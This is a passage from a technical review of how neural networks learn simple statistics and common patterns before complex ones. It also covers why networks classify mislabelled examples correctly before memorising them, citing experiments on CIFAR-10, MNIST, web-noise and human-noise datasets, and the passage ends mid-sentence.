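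Any distribution with third-order structure also has higher-order structure, so the group could not keep adding one order at a time. They used image generators to make the more accurate clones. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each clone and on the real images, always from the same starting weights, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images throughout.

| Source of the training images | What the images reproduce | Accuracy equals that of training on real images for |
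|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | averages and covariances | about 50 steps |
| One generative adversarial network per class | some higher-order statistics as well | about 1,000 steps |
| A diffusion model, with labels from another network | higher-order statistics more closely | about 2,000 steps |

The Gaussian images were as good as real ones for only about fifty steps, roughly an eighth of an epoch. The group found the same order in fully connected networks, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A ResNet already trained on ImageNet also learned in this order, so the effect does not require random starting weights.

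Two networks can be equally accurate but make different errors, so equal accuracy does not prove that they use the same information. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) therefore reversed the experiment, training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones at many points during training. They made the artificial images as random as possible while preserving chosen statistics of each class. For the first-order test, they drew each pixel independently from the values that pixel takes in the class. For the second-order test, they also preserved the covariances between pixels.

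They also edited real images. For instance, they gave pictures of airplanes the averages and covariances of the bird class while changing the pictures as little as possible. A network that relied on those statistics should classify the edited pictures as birds, while one unaffected by the edit would still classify them as airplanes and so assign the new class less than 10% of the time. One convolutional network assigned the new class to more than 40% of the edited images after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps.

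### What the U-shaped curves show

The loss on the artificial images fell early in training and later rose again. Accuracy on the first-order images peaked earlier, and at a lower value, than accuracy on the second-order images. By the end of training, accuracy had often fallen below the 10% expected from guessing. Belrose and colleagues saw a similar order in language models, which learned the statistics of single words before those of word pairs.

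The falling part of the U indicates that averages and covariances are enough for the network's early answers. The rising part indicates that its later answers depend on features that these images lack. This rise is not overfitting, because the artificial images are not the kind of data the network is learning to classify, and performance on real photographs can improve at the same time. The rise also does not prove that the network has lost the low-order information. The network may still use that information, but a missing or misleading higher-order feature may outweigh it. On real photographs, low-order and higher-order features usually favor the same class, so the U-shape is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that networks retain what they learn in the linear phase.

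The size of the effect depends on the data. On MNIST, the rise was small, probably because images with the right averages and covariances are already recognisable digits. For photographs of house numbers, no network ever did better than guessing on the first-order images. Belrose and colleagues suggest that colours, fonts and backgrounds vary too much in these photographs for single pixels to be informative.

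Both groups explain the order by expanding a formula into successive terms. For an input x with a single pixel and average value m, the average loss is

L(m) + L″(m)/2 × average of (x − m)² + L‴(m)/6 × average of (x − m)³ + …

The next term is divided by 24, the one after by 120, and so on. If the derivatives of the loss are moderate at the start of training, the first terms, which contain only low-order statistics, dominate. This makes it plausible that networks learn these statistics first, but Belrose and colleagues present the argument as an intuition, not a proof.

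Refinetti and colleagues analyzed a single unit mathematically. While its weights are still small, each weight changes in proportion to the difference between the two classes' average values for its pixel. Covariances enter the formula only at the next order of approximation.

### A constant answer comes first

Before a network uses even the class averages, it may learn an answer that does not depend on the image. If 70% of the training images show cats and 30% show dogs, the best constant answer under squared error is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks approach the best constant answer early in training and only later distinguish between inputs. In CIFAR-10, all classes are equally common, so this answer is 10% for each class. It is no more accurate than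 guessing, so this stage is not visible in an accuracy curve.

The group used a task with eight inputs, each with three correct labels. Some labels applied to several inputs and others to only one. Convolutional networks received handwritten digits as inputs, while ten people learned over three days which plants belonged to which planets. Early on, both the networks and the people chose the most widely shared labels too often, including for inputs they did not apply to. Another 46 people learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

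Bias terms can produce this effect in networks. A bias term acts like an extra input that is always 1, so every example contributes to training it, whereas only images that contain a feature of one digit contribute to training that feature. In the kernel argument, a bias term on the output adds the same amount to every Hᵢⱼ, which speeds up the correction of any error that all examples share. Rubruck and colleagues proved that simplified networks without nonlinear units learn the constant answer first if they have bias terms and the data are sufficiently symmetrical.

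Similarity between images can have the same effect. Convolutional networks without bias terms still learned the constant answer first on ordinary MNIST digits, but not when the group moved each class of digits to its own part of a larger image, so that different classes shared no pixels. The experiments cannot determine which of these causes, if either, applies to people.

### One pattern, several degrees of simplicity

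The measures can disagree about the same pattern. One set of experiments by Rahaman and colleagues used points on a flower-shaped curve, whose distance from the centre is

1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

where z goes from 0 to 1 around the flower and L is the number of petals. Take a flower with 20 petals and label a point A if its distance from the centre is more than 1, and B if it is less.

- Along the curve, the label changes 40 times in one round, so the pattern has a high frequency.
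- In the plane, a single circle separates the classes, and the distance from the centre changes only gradually.
- The average position is the centre for both classes, so class averages are useless. The points of class A are more spread out, however, so second-order statistics are enough.
- No straight line separates the classes, so the pattern is not simple for a linear classifier.

Rahaman and colleagues found that a wave's frequency in the plane affects how easily a network learns it. They defined the same ten waves along flower-shaped curves with different numbers of petals, and the network learned the high-frequency waves more easily on curves with more petals.

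Refinetti and colleagues trained a single unit to separate two rectangular groups of points. It first used the class averages, then the covariances and finally higher-order statistics, and its accuracy rose at each stage. Its decision boundary remained a straight line and only turned to a better angle, so the function never became more complex in shape. An increase in the order of the statistics a network uses is therefore not evidence that its learned function is becoming more complex.

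### Are the patterns simple or just frequent?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, may make these frequent patterns simple as well. Networks would then learn low frequencies and low-order statistics first because they are common in photographs, not because they are simple.

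The constant answer fits this proposal well, since all examples share it. The experiments on CIFAR-10 clones cannot rule out the proposal, because they do not vary how common a pattern is separately from how simple it is.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a training set in which a simple pattern determines the labels of one part and a complex pattern determines the labels of the other. They would vary the size of the two parts, for example from 90% simple and 10% complex to the reverse, and record when the network learns each pattern. If only frequency matters, the network should learn the more common pattern first, and learn both at the same time when they are equally common. If only simplicity matters, it should always learn the simple pattern first.

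Biderman and colleagues report no such test, and it seems that nobody has carried it out on image networks. The closest result comes from Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, who varied how densely the training examples cover different regions. For data on a circle, they found that the time to learn a wave of frequency k in a region with density p grows as

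k² / p

Both explanations are partly right, because how fast a network learns a wave depends on both the wave's frequency and the density of the data. Where the density is the same, the network learns slow waves first. A wave with three times the frequency takes nine times as long to learn, but nine times the density makes up for it. In one experiment, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow part of the target well in a sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast part in a dense region. Stopping early enough to keep fast noise out of the dense region would therefore also have lost part of the slow signal in the sparse one. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that low frequencies also come first for more general kinds of uneven data.

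In the formula of Basri and colleagues, doubling both k and p doubles the learning time, even though the number of examples per cycle stays the same. The formula therefore does not support defending the frequency explanation on the grounds that a fast wave has fewer examples in each cycle, which makes each rise and fall a rarer pattern. The same defense could be applied to the networks of Shah and colleagues that preferred a linear feature to equally reliable 5-slab features, since each slab contains only some of the examples.

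This evidence is limited because the formula comes from the theory of very wide, fully connected networks, and the density of examples is only one way to define how common a pattern is. Wang and colleagues more directly changed how common the patterns were, and language models still learned their artificial task in a similar order. But they only made the easy examples more common. Making them rare would have been a harder test for an explanation based on simplicity.

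## Why mislabelled examples are first classified correctly

Common patterns are hard to separate from simple ones in ordinary photographs, because nobody knows in advance which patterns the photographs contain. Wrong labels are easier to study, because experimenters who add them know which ones they are. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random, and tracked its predictions on the mislabelled images separately. At first, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, even though the loss penalised it for doing so, but later it switched to the wrong labels.

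Baygorrea and Gomes later measured the same sequence in detail on MNIST. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise level. When they corrupted a label, they always replaced it with a wrong one. The retained fraction is the share of mislabelled training examples that the network assigns to their true class. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

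| Wrong labels | Retained fraction at epoch 5 | Epoch when the memorised fraction reaches 10% | Epoch when it reaches 50% | Epoch when it reaches 90% | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 0.957 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 0.938 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 0.828 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

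At epoch 5, the memorised fraction was still 0.03 or less at every noise level, although the networks had already fitted nearly all the correct labels. With 40% of the labels wrong, for example, their accuracy on the given labels was 59.1%, close to the 60% that a network would have scored by recognising every digit. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation began. By the end of training, it had fallen almost to the share of correct labels in the training set, which is roughly the accuracy you would get by copying the label of the most similar training digit.

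These figures come from one kind of network, which Baygorrea and Gomes tested only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with artificial noise. Their main runs used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, and none of the runs with wrong labels reached 99.9% accuracy on the training set. Additional runs with SGD did, typically after 113 to 122 epochs. Both fractions require the true labels, so nobody can calculate them for a dataset whose errors are unknown.

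The results looked different when the wrong labels followed a rule. In a further set of runs, every wrong label was the next digit up, so a mislabelled 2 always became a 3 and a mislabelled 9 became a 0. With 40% of the labels wrong in this way, the memorised fraction was already 0.210 after one epoch. But the networks also answered "3" for many correctly labelled 2s. If their answers had not depended at all on which images were mislabelled, the fraction would have been 0.194. Correcting for this gives

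(0.210 − 0.194) / (1 − 0.194) ≈ 0.02

so the networks had memorised almost nothing. They had learned that 2s are often labelled "3", which is a pattern that many examples share. The corrected fraction reached 10% after about 7 epochs and 50% after about 17, compared with 12 and 20 epochs when the same number of wrong labels were spread evenly over the other digits.

### Early learning in a linear model

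Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two stages, so the effect does not require depth or any hidden layer. Their data consist of two clusters of points in p dimensions, one for each class. The centres are v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1, and every coordinate of every point also has random noise with standard deviation σ. The model calculates a score θ·x from its weights θ and converts it into a probability for class A:

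q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the model assigns to the given label. If y is 1 for the given label A and 0 for B, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

λ × average of (y − q)x

The size of y − q is the probability that the model assigns to the other label. The larger it is, the more the example changes the weights, so an example that the model already fits well has little effect.

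Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, and ignore the random noise for now. If the weights start at zero, q is 0.5 for every point, and every example pushes with strength 0.5. Correctly labelled examples of both classes push the weights towards v, because for class B both x and y − q have the opposite sign. Mislabelled examples push the other way. The net push towards v is

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3

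The weights therefore move towards v, and the model begins to classify every point by its cluster, including the mislabelled ones.

Now suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the true class of every point. A clean example pushes with a strength of 0.05, and a mislabelled one with 0.95. The totals are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the clean examples and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for the mislabelled ones. The clean examples now have about a fifth of the total effect of the mislabelled ones, even though there are four times as many of them.

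This imbalance leads to memorisation only because the model can also use the random noise. If it could use only the direction v, it would settle at a probability of 0.8 for the true class, where both totals are 0.16, and would still classify every point correctly. Each point is displaced from its cluster's centre in its own direction, and in many dimensions these directions are almost at right angles. Moving the weights along a mislabelled example's displacement can therefore change that example's score a great deal, with little effect on the other scores. The displacements serve the same purpose as the private coordinates in the model of Nakkiran and colleagues. They also allow the model to become more than 80% confident about clean examples.

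The theorem covers the case in which σ is small, the weights start in a random direction, and p is somewhat smaller than the number of examples n. With 20% wrong labels, p must be between 0.8n and n. As n and p grow, each of the following statements becomes almost certain:

1. At the start, the model assigns the true class to about half of the mislabelled examples, as guessing would.
2. Until the weights have a component of 0.1 along v, at least a sixth of the length of every step is in that direction.
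3. When they reach that point, the model assigns the true class to more than 99.99% of the mislabelled examples.
4. Over the same period, the pushes from clean examples shrink on average, and those from mislabelled examples grow.
5. If training continues indefinitely, the model fits every given label.

The last statement depends on whether any linear classifier can fit the noisy labels. The proof shows that the probability that none can is at most twice the probability of n − p or fewer wrong labels. With 1,000 examples in 900 dimensions, the expected number of wrong labels is 200, with a standard deviation of about 13, so having 100 or fewer is practically impossible. If a linear classifier can fit the labels, gradient descent on this loss is known to find one.

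The theorem shows that the balance shifts from the clean examples towards the mislabelled ones, but it does not establish when the mislabelled ones begin to outweigh the clean ones. It also does not apply when there are more dimensions than examples. Even so, in a simulation with 50 points in 100 dimensions and 40% of the labels flipped, the model first predicted the true labels and then memorised the wrong ones.

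In a deep network, the gradient for each example contains the same difference between the predicted probabilities and the given label, but multiplied by a factor that changes during training. When Liu and colleagues measured these differences in their ResNet, those for clean examples dominated early in training and those for mislabelled examples later. This supports the analogy with linear models, but extending the theory to deep networks remained an open problem.

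### Majority, not truth

A similar calculation explains why a network can still learn the true classes early in training when 80% of the labels are wrong. Suppose a model with ten classes starts by giving each a probability of 0.1, and consider only the images of one true class. On average, these images push the model towards any given label by that label's share among them minus 0.1.

| Wrong labels | Push towards the true class | Push towards the most common wrong class |
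|---|---|---|
| 40%, all the next digit up | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| 80%, spread over nine classes | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.089 − 0.1 ≈ −0.01 |
| 100%, spread over nine classes | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0.111 − 0.1 ≈ 0.01 |

When 80% of the labels are wrong but spread evenly, only the true class still gets a positive push. When 40% of the labels are replaced with the next digit, the push towards that digit is more than half as strong as the push towards the true one. It is therefore not surprising that networks learned both answers in the first epoch.

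If all the labels are wrong, the model should learn to avoid the true class. Baygorrea and Gomes observed this in their networks, whose test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. When they drew the labels at random from all ten digits, so that some were right by chance, test accuracy was 10.1%.

Early in training, networks learn whatever the given labels of similar images have in common. This is the true class only if the labelling errors are scattered, and errors in labels from the web are often less scattered. On some arithmetic tasks, networks instead memorise individual examples before they learn the general pattern.

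### How far the weights have to move

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, studied networks with one hidden layer trained with squared-error loss. They assumed that the inputs form tight clusters and that all inputs in a cluster have the same true label, a number between −1 and 1.

Suppose a cluster consists of ten almost identical inputs, eight labelled 1 and two mislabelled −1. Early in training, the network gives all ten nearly the same output. The best single output is the average of the labels, 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to −1, so the network classifies all ten inputs correctly. To fit the two wrong labels, it must give very different outputs for almost identical inputs, which requires larger weights. Li and colleagues proved that the weights then have to move at least a distance roughly proportional to

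(difference between the labels) / (distance between the inputs)

If two inputs with different labels are half as far apart, this minimum distance doubles.

The kernel argument in the previous section implies that an error shared by a whole cluster shrinks quickly, because it is a combination of eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Errors that distinguish neighbouring inputs lie along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so they shrink slowly.

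Li and colleagues also proved that, after a limited number of steps, a sufficiently wide network classifies every input in the clusters correctly. The number of steps depends on the clusters, not on how many examples they contain. The proof holds only if the share of wrong labels in each cluster is at most an eighth of the gap between neighbouring class labels. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the gap is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels can be wrong. With ten classes spaced evenly over the same interval, the gap is 2/9, so less than 3% can be wrong. In practice, networks can still learn the correct classes with far more wrong labels. The proof's limit is probably low partly because it represents the classes as different values of a single number.

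Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 3,000 MNIST digits and found that its weights moved further from their starting values when more of the labels were wrong. This result agrees with the theory but does not show that distance causes memorisation. They suggested that penalising this distance might work as an alternative to early stopping.

### Coherent gradients

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed a more general explanation that does not assume the data form clusters. Each step of gradient descent adds up the gradients of individual examples. Where these gradients point in the same direction, they reinforce one another, so the weights change fastest in ways that help many examples at once.

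Suppose there are only two examples, a and b, and the network can improve its answer to each in two equally effective ways. One way uses weights that matter only for that example, and the other uses weights that matter for both. The sum of the gradients is

(private part of a) + 2 × (shared part) + (private part of b)

so the shared weights change twice as fast as the private ones. With a thousand examples in agreement, they would change a thousand times as fast.

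The loss also falls faster when the examples' gradients agree. For a small gradient step, the decrease in total loss is proportional to the squared length of the summed gradient. For 100 gradients of length 1, that squared length is 10,000 if they all point the same way and 100 if they are all at right angles to one another. For a network with one output and squared error, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the product of their errors times the kernel entry Hᵢⱼ, so coherence and the kernel describe the same interaction between examples.

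A mislabelled image of a cat resembles other cat images, but its wrong label pushes the weights in a different direction, so its gradient is similar to few others. Chatterjee therefore predicted that networks would fit clean examples faster, and tested this by training a network with one hidden layer on MNIST after shuffling the labels of 25%, 50% or 75% of the images. The network fitted the clean examples first. Its rate of learning on them was closer to the rate with no shuffled labels, while its rate on the mislabelled examples was closer to the rate with all labels shuffled.

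This agrees with the hypothesis but also with most others, since the order of learning was already known. A more specific measurement was each group's share of the decrease in loss at each step. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, clean examples contributed more at first and mislabelled ones more later. With 75% shuffled, there was no crossover. Chatterjee called the difference between an average clean and an average mislabelled example over the first ten steps "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

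The stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed gradient descent. For each weight and each batch of 100 examples, Chatterjee replaced the c largest and c smallest gradients with the nearest value among the rest. If only one or two examples have large gradients for a weight, this removes most of their influence, while a change shared by forty examples remains. Ordinary SGD memorised the incorrect labels, but with c at 2 or more, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels. Larger values of c also made the correct labels harder to fit, and after a time accuracy declined.

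In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) applied the idea to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with noise in the inputs instead of the labels. At each step, they took three small batches and used the median of the three gradients for each weight instead of the average. If the gradients for a weight are 0, 0 and 9, the average is 3 but the median is 0, so the median removes a change that comes from only one batch. When random pixels replaced half of the images, the median version learned the real images but not the noise, while averaging learned both. When all the images were noise, the median version learned nothing. On the ordinary dataset, it still reached almost 100% training accuracy. These results are good evidence that memorisation depends on weight changes that come from only a few examples.

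Chatterjee and Zielinski also measured coherence directly, by estimating how many examples benefit from a step that improves one of them. The estimate is 1 if the examples' gradients are all at right angles to each other, and equals the number of examples if the gradients are identical. For a ResNet-50 on a sample of 50,000 real ImageNet images, the estimate peaked at about 40 and stayed near 20 while the loss was falling. For images of random pixels, it was usually below 5.

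The measure did not always distinguish real data from noise so clearly. In AlexNet, coherence on random pixels also reached 40, although later in training and at less than half of the peak for real images. Only some layers behaved as the theory predicts, such as the first, where the estimate for random pixels stayed close to 1. Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute the high coherence on noise to averaging over the whole network. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because such a result then does not count against it.

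### Are easy examples simple?

Arpit and colleagues thought that networks learn easy examples early because simple patterns explain them. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that this doesn't explain what makes a pattern simple or why networks learn it early. In their account, an easy example is one whose gradient agrees with those of many others. Ease therefore depends on the rest of the training set and the current weights as well as on the example itself. An unusual photograph of a cat could become easy if thousands of similar ones were added to the training set. They also cite starting weights designed to make learning harder, which change the difficulty of examples without changing the data.

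They tested this account by dividing ImageNet into easy images, which a ResNet-50 reliably learns early, and hard images, which it reliably learns late, with 500,000 training images in each group. Networks trained on the easy images had more coherent gradients and a smaller gap between training and test performance. When they trained a network on a single image at a time, they found no statistically significant difference in how long easy and hard images took to learn. The advantage of easy images therefore seems to depend on training them with other images.

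Chatterjee and Zielinski also considered whether gradient descent works through functions of increasing complexity. If so, they argued, easy images should be far from the final decision boundary, and a network trained only on hard images should classify easy ones well. The network trained on hard images classified only 17% of easy images correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other easy images.

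This rules out the idea that easy images only show more clearly the same features that a network learns from hard images. It is consistent with easy images containing a simple feature that hard ones lack, since a network could hardly learn that feature from images without it. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, for instance, networks relied more on a linear feature than on more complex ones that were equally reliable. Every example contained all of these features, so the number of examples that shared a feature cannot explain the difference.

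Coherent gradients could still account for it if the linear feature produces better-aligned gradients, but the feature and the network would then have to explain that alignment. The formula k²/p from the previous section separates these two influences for one simple kind of data, where p reflects how many examples support a pattern and k reflects how little they agree. Nobody has a comparable formula for photographs. In this theory, "shared" means shared by the gradients of a particular network at a particular time.

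### Methods that use early learning

Because networks fit clean examples first, a high loss early in training suggests that a label is wrong. Small-loss selection therefore trains the network on examples with a small loss. In one version, co-teaching, two networks train together, and each learns from examples on which the other has a small loss.

Baygorrea and Gomes found on MNIST that loss distinguishes mislabelled examples from clean ones better early in training. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. With 80% of the labels wrong, the probability was 0.977 for the average loss over the first 10 epochs, but only 0.722 over the first 50, because by then the networks had memorised many of the wrong labels.

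Training on examples selected for their small loss is also slow, as Liu and colleagues note, because these examples change the weights only slightly. The linear model helps to explain this effect. The selected examples may also be too similar to one another to represent the whole task.

Their own method, early-learning regularisation, keeps all the examples and adds a term to the loss. For every example it stores a running average t of the network's past predictions, which early in training tends to favour the true class. If p is the current set of class probabilities, the additional term is

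γ × average of log(1 − p·t)

where γ sets the strength. The term becomes smaller when the network agrees with its earlier predictions.

Suppose there are two classes, and both p and t give the true class 0.9 and the other class 0.1. The ordinary loss pushes towards the true class with strength 0.1 for a clean example, and away from it with strength 0.9 for a mislabelled one. With γ = 2, the additional term adds a push of 0.8 towards the true class in both cases. The clean example then pushes towards the true class with strength 0.9 and the mislabelled one pushes away from it with strength 0.1, which reverses the imbalance that otherwise leads to memorisation.

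On CIFAR-10, the method raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% random labels, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% random labels. On a million clothing pictures from shopping websites, it raised a larger network's accuracy by less, from 69.1% to 72.9%. A more obvious approach, which penalises any difference between the current prediction p and its running average t, failed. The average lags behind the prediction, so when the network becomes more confident about a true class, the penalty reduces that confidence.

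Early stopping also benefits from early learning, and it does not need a validation set with correct labels. A network that recognises every digit agrees with more of the noisy validation labels than one that has memorised the different errors in its training set, so accuracy on those labels still indicates when to stop. When Baygorrea and Gomes used 1,000 validation images with noisy labels, test accuracy at the chosen epoch was within 0.4 percentage points of the best for up to 60% noise, and within 2.0 points on average at 80%. Training to the end lowered test accuracy by between 12 and 66 points.

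### What hidden layers retain

Once a network has memorised its training labels, its predictions on the training images carry about as much information about the true classes as the given labels do. Baygorrea and Gomes measured this as mutual information, scaled so that 1 means a prediction always determines the true class. With 40% of the labels wrong, the networks' predictions after 200 epochs scored 0.325, and the given labels scored 0.326.

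Networks that memorise shuffled labels can retain information in their hidden layers that supports generalisation to the true labels, according to Baygorrea and Gomes, who cite the 2026 journal version of *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Ketha and Ramaswamy. The early solution may therefore remain in the hidden layers even when the network's outputs no longer reflect it.

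Such information might not influence the network's answers. Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks, for example, carried information about photographs but relied on digits. However, Stephenson and colleagues reset only the last few layers in their experiment, and their result suggests that, at least in their networks, the earlier layers still supplied features that a small part of the network could use to generalise.

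## Labelling errors from the web and from people

Random flips scatter wrong labels among images that have nothing else in common, and explanations of early learning rely on that. Errors in ordinary datasets usually have causes, such as a search for "ladybug" that also returns flies, or a Honda Civic that looks much like a Honda Accord from the side. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, tested the 2017 claim on errors from web searches and concluded that networks "may not learn patterns first" when trained on such errors.

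### Replacing correct images with wrong ones from the web

The group started from two datasets, Mini-ImageNet, with 100 varied classes taken from ImageNet, and Stanford Cars, with 196 classes of car. They collected more images for these classes with Google's image search and asked three to five people whether each label was correct. They gathered about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images and found that roughly 67,000 of the images had wrong labels.

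To make a training set with 20% noise, Jiang and colleagues replaced 20% of the original images in each class with web images that did not belong to it, and left the labels as they were. They did this at ten noise levels from 0% to 80%. They also made training sets with random flips at the same levels, keeping the original images and changing some labels to another class. They trained a large convolutional network on each set and tested it on correctly labelled images. Some networks started from random weights, and others from weights already trained on ImageNet.

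The two kinds of noise also differ in what a network learns by fitting them. When it fits a flipped label, it learns a wrong answer about something that will appear in the test set. Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024) point out in *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise* that most mislabelled web images show things outside the list of classes. A network that learns to call flies ladybugs loses little test accuracy if no test image shows a fly.

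### The drop from peak to final accuracy

Jiang and colleagues measured early learning by how far test accuracy fell from its peak during training to the end of training. They reasoned that a large drop means the network had found a good pattern early and then lost it. They report that the drop was large under random flips, considerably smaller under web noise and close to zero for web noise on Stanford Cars. It was also smaller when they built the training sets entirely from web images. They hypothesized that wrong web images are more complicated because they come from an unlimited number of classes, and that this makes it harder for networks to pick out meaningful patterns.

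The accuracies do not fit this hypothesis well. For networks that started from random weights, the peak accuracy, averaged over the ten noise levels, was 58.3% with flips and 64.9% with web errors on Mini-ImageNet, and 53.8% and 77.7% on Stanford Cars. Networks trained with web errors evidently found patterns at least as useful as those found by networks trained with flips.

The paper's appendix gives peak and final accuracy at every noise level. The table shows some of these figures, in per cent, for ordinary training.

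| Dataset | Starting weights | Wrong labels | Random flips: peak, final | Web errors: peak, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | random | 20% | 63.0, 58.0 | 68.3, 60.3 |
| Mini-ImageNet | random | 40% | 56.9, 43.5 | 64.5, 54.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet | random | 60% | 44.6, 26.0 | 57.6, 49.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet | pretrained | 40% | 81.6, 61.0 | 80.7, 74.0 |
| Stanford Cars | random | 20% | 69.9, 69.0 | 84.9, 84.7 |
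| Stanford Cars | random | 40% | 40.4, 37.2 | 77.4, 76.9 |
| Stanford Cars | random | 60% | 9.1, 6.8 | 66.2, 66.2 |
| Stanford Cars | pretrained | 40% | 69.3, 56.8 | 82.2, 81.4 |

(The appendix labels both of its Stanford Cars tables "from scratch", but the averages of one match the paper's figures for pretrained networks.)

These figures weaken the contrast between the two kinds of noise. On Mini-ImageNet with random starting weights, web errors caused a slightly larger drop than flips at every level up to 30%, but flips caused the larger drop above that. Part of the drop on Mini-ImageNet was not caused by wrong labels, because accuracy fell by 2.4 points even when the web series' training set contained none. On Stanford Cars with random starting weights, flips never caused a drop of more than 3.2 points, and the drop was only 0.1 points with 30% of the labels flipped, so a drop near zero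 on this dataset is not unique to web errors.

The contrast is clear for pretrained networks, but they are a poor test of what a network learns first. Before they saw any noisy labels, they had learned the ImageNet classes, which include every Mini-ImageNet class, from correct labels. Their high accuracy early in training may come largely from this pretraining.

### Two readings of a small drop

A small drop in test accuracy after its peak could mean that a network fits the correctly and wrongly labelled images at the same pace, or that it fits the correctly labelled ones first but loses little accuracy when it later fits the rest. The drop is also limited when the network has learned almost nothing, as with 60% flips on Stanford Cars, where accuracy peaked at 9.1%.

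Albert and colleagues trained one network on the whole training set of the web-noise version of Mini-ImageNet and another on only the images that people had judged correct. Removing the wrong images raised accuracy from 56.9% to 60.2% when they made up 20% of the set, and from 38.5% to 46.2% when they made up 80%. If a network in this set-up first learned from the correct images alone and then memorised the rest, we would expect its accuracy to fall by only about 3 points in the first case and 8 in the second, so a modest drop is compatible with the network having learned only from correct images early in training.

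Albert and colleagues also trained a network on the images that a detector had classified as correct because their loss was small. It reached 59.5% and 45.1%, most of the possible gain, which suggests that wrong web images are harder to fit than correct ones. But this is indirect evidence about ordinary training, because the detector's classifications came from the end of training with a method designed to resist noise.

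Counting predictions on the wrong images themselves would decide between the two readings. After every epoch, someone would record how often the network gives three groups of images their given labels:

- correctly labelled training images
- wrong web images in the training set
- wrong web images from the same searches that were not in the training set

The third group is needed because a network that has learned what ladybugs look like may label a fly as a ladybug even if it never trained on that picture. Only the difference between the second and third groups would indicate memorisation. The retained fraction works for random flips but not for most web errors, because the correct class for an image such as the fly is not on the list.

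Nobody seems to have published this measurement, although the data for it exist. Jiang and colleagues found 54,400 wrong images for the Mini-ImageNet training set and released all the images with the judgements. At 40% noise, the training set uses about 20,000 of the wrong images. The measurement is impossible for many other real datasets, because nobody has verified their labels. Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues had this problem in *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021). They used the catalogue of a Swedish online shop, whose staff estimated that 10% to 20% of products were in the wrong category.

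Jiang and colleagues suggest that early stopping may help less with web noise, and this advice does not depend on the order of learning. The drop is exactly the accuracy that a perfectly timed stop would save. With 40% web errors and random starting weights, the saving is a worthwhile 9.8 points on Mini-ImageNet but only 0.5 points on Stanford Cars.

### Errors made by people

Human mistakes are easier to study when every image belongs to one of the listed classes. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers labelled each image, and all three agreed on about 60% of the images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions. In the version that uses the majority label, 9% of the labels are wrong. The error rate is about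 18% when one worker's label is used, and 40% when a wrong label is chosen wherever any worker gave one.

People confused some pairs of classes, such as trucks and automobiles, much more often than others. To test whether errors also depended on the particular image, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar images. The pattern of errors differed between groups far more than it would if mistakes depended only on the class. They also made a synthetic version that kept the human rates of confusion between classes but chose the mislabelled images at random.

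With ordinary training, networks trained on the human labels had lower test accuracy than those trained on the synthetic ones, by 4.4 points at 9% noise and 9.0 points at 40%. Human errors were thus more harmful than synthetic ones, whereas web errors had been less harmful than random flips. One reason may be that the comparisons differ, since Jiang and colleagues used flips spread evenly over all classes. Another may be that the mislabelled images in CIFAR-10N belong to the ten classes. If people label a certain kind of deer "horse", the network will misclassify similar deer in the test set.

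Wei and colleagues also tracked memorisation during training, counting an image as memorised once the network gave any class a probability above 0.95. They found that networks memorised more easily with human labels than with synthetic ones, and attributed this to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images. But a network can be confident about an image it hasn't memorised if many similar images have the same wrong label.

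Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) separated these cases in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*. They trained 1,500 ResNet-34 networks on a version of CIFAR-10N with 17% errors, each time leaving out a random 30% of a chosen set of images. The memorisation score of an example is

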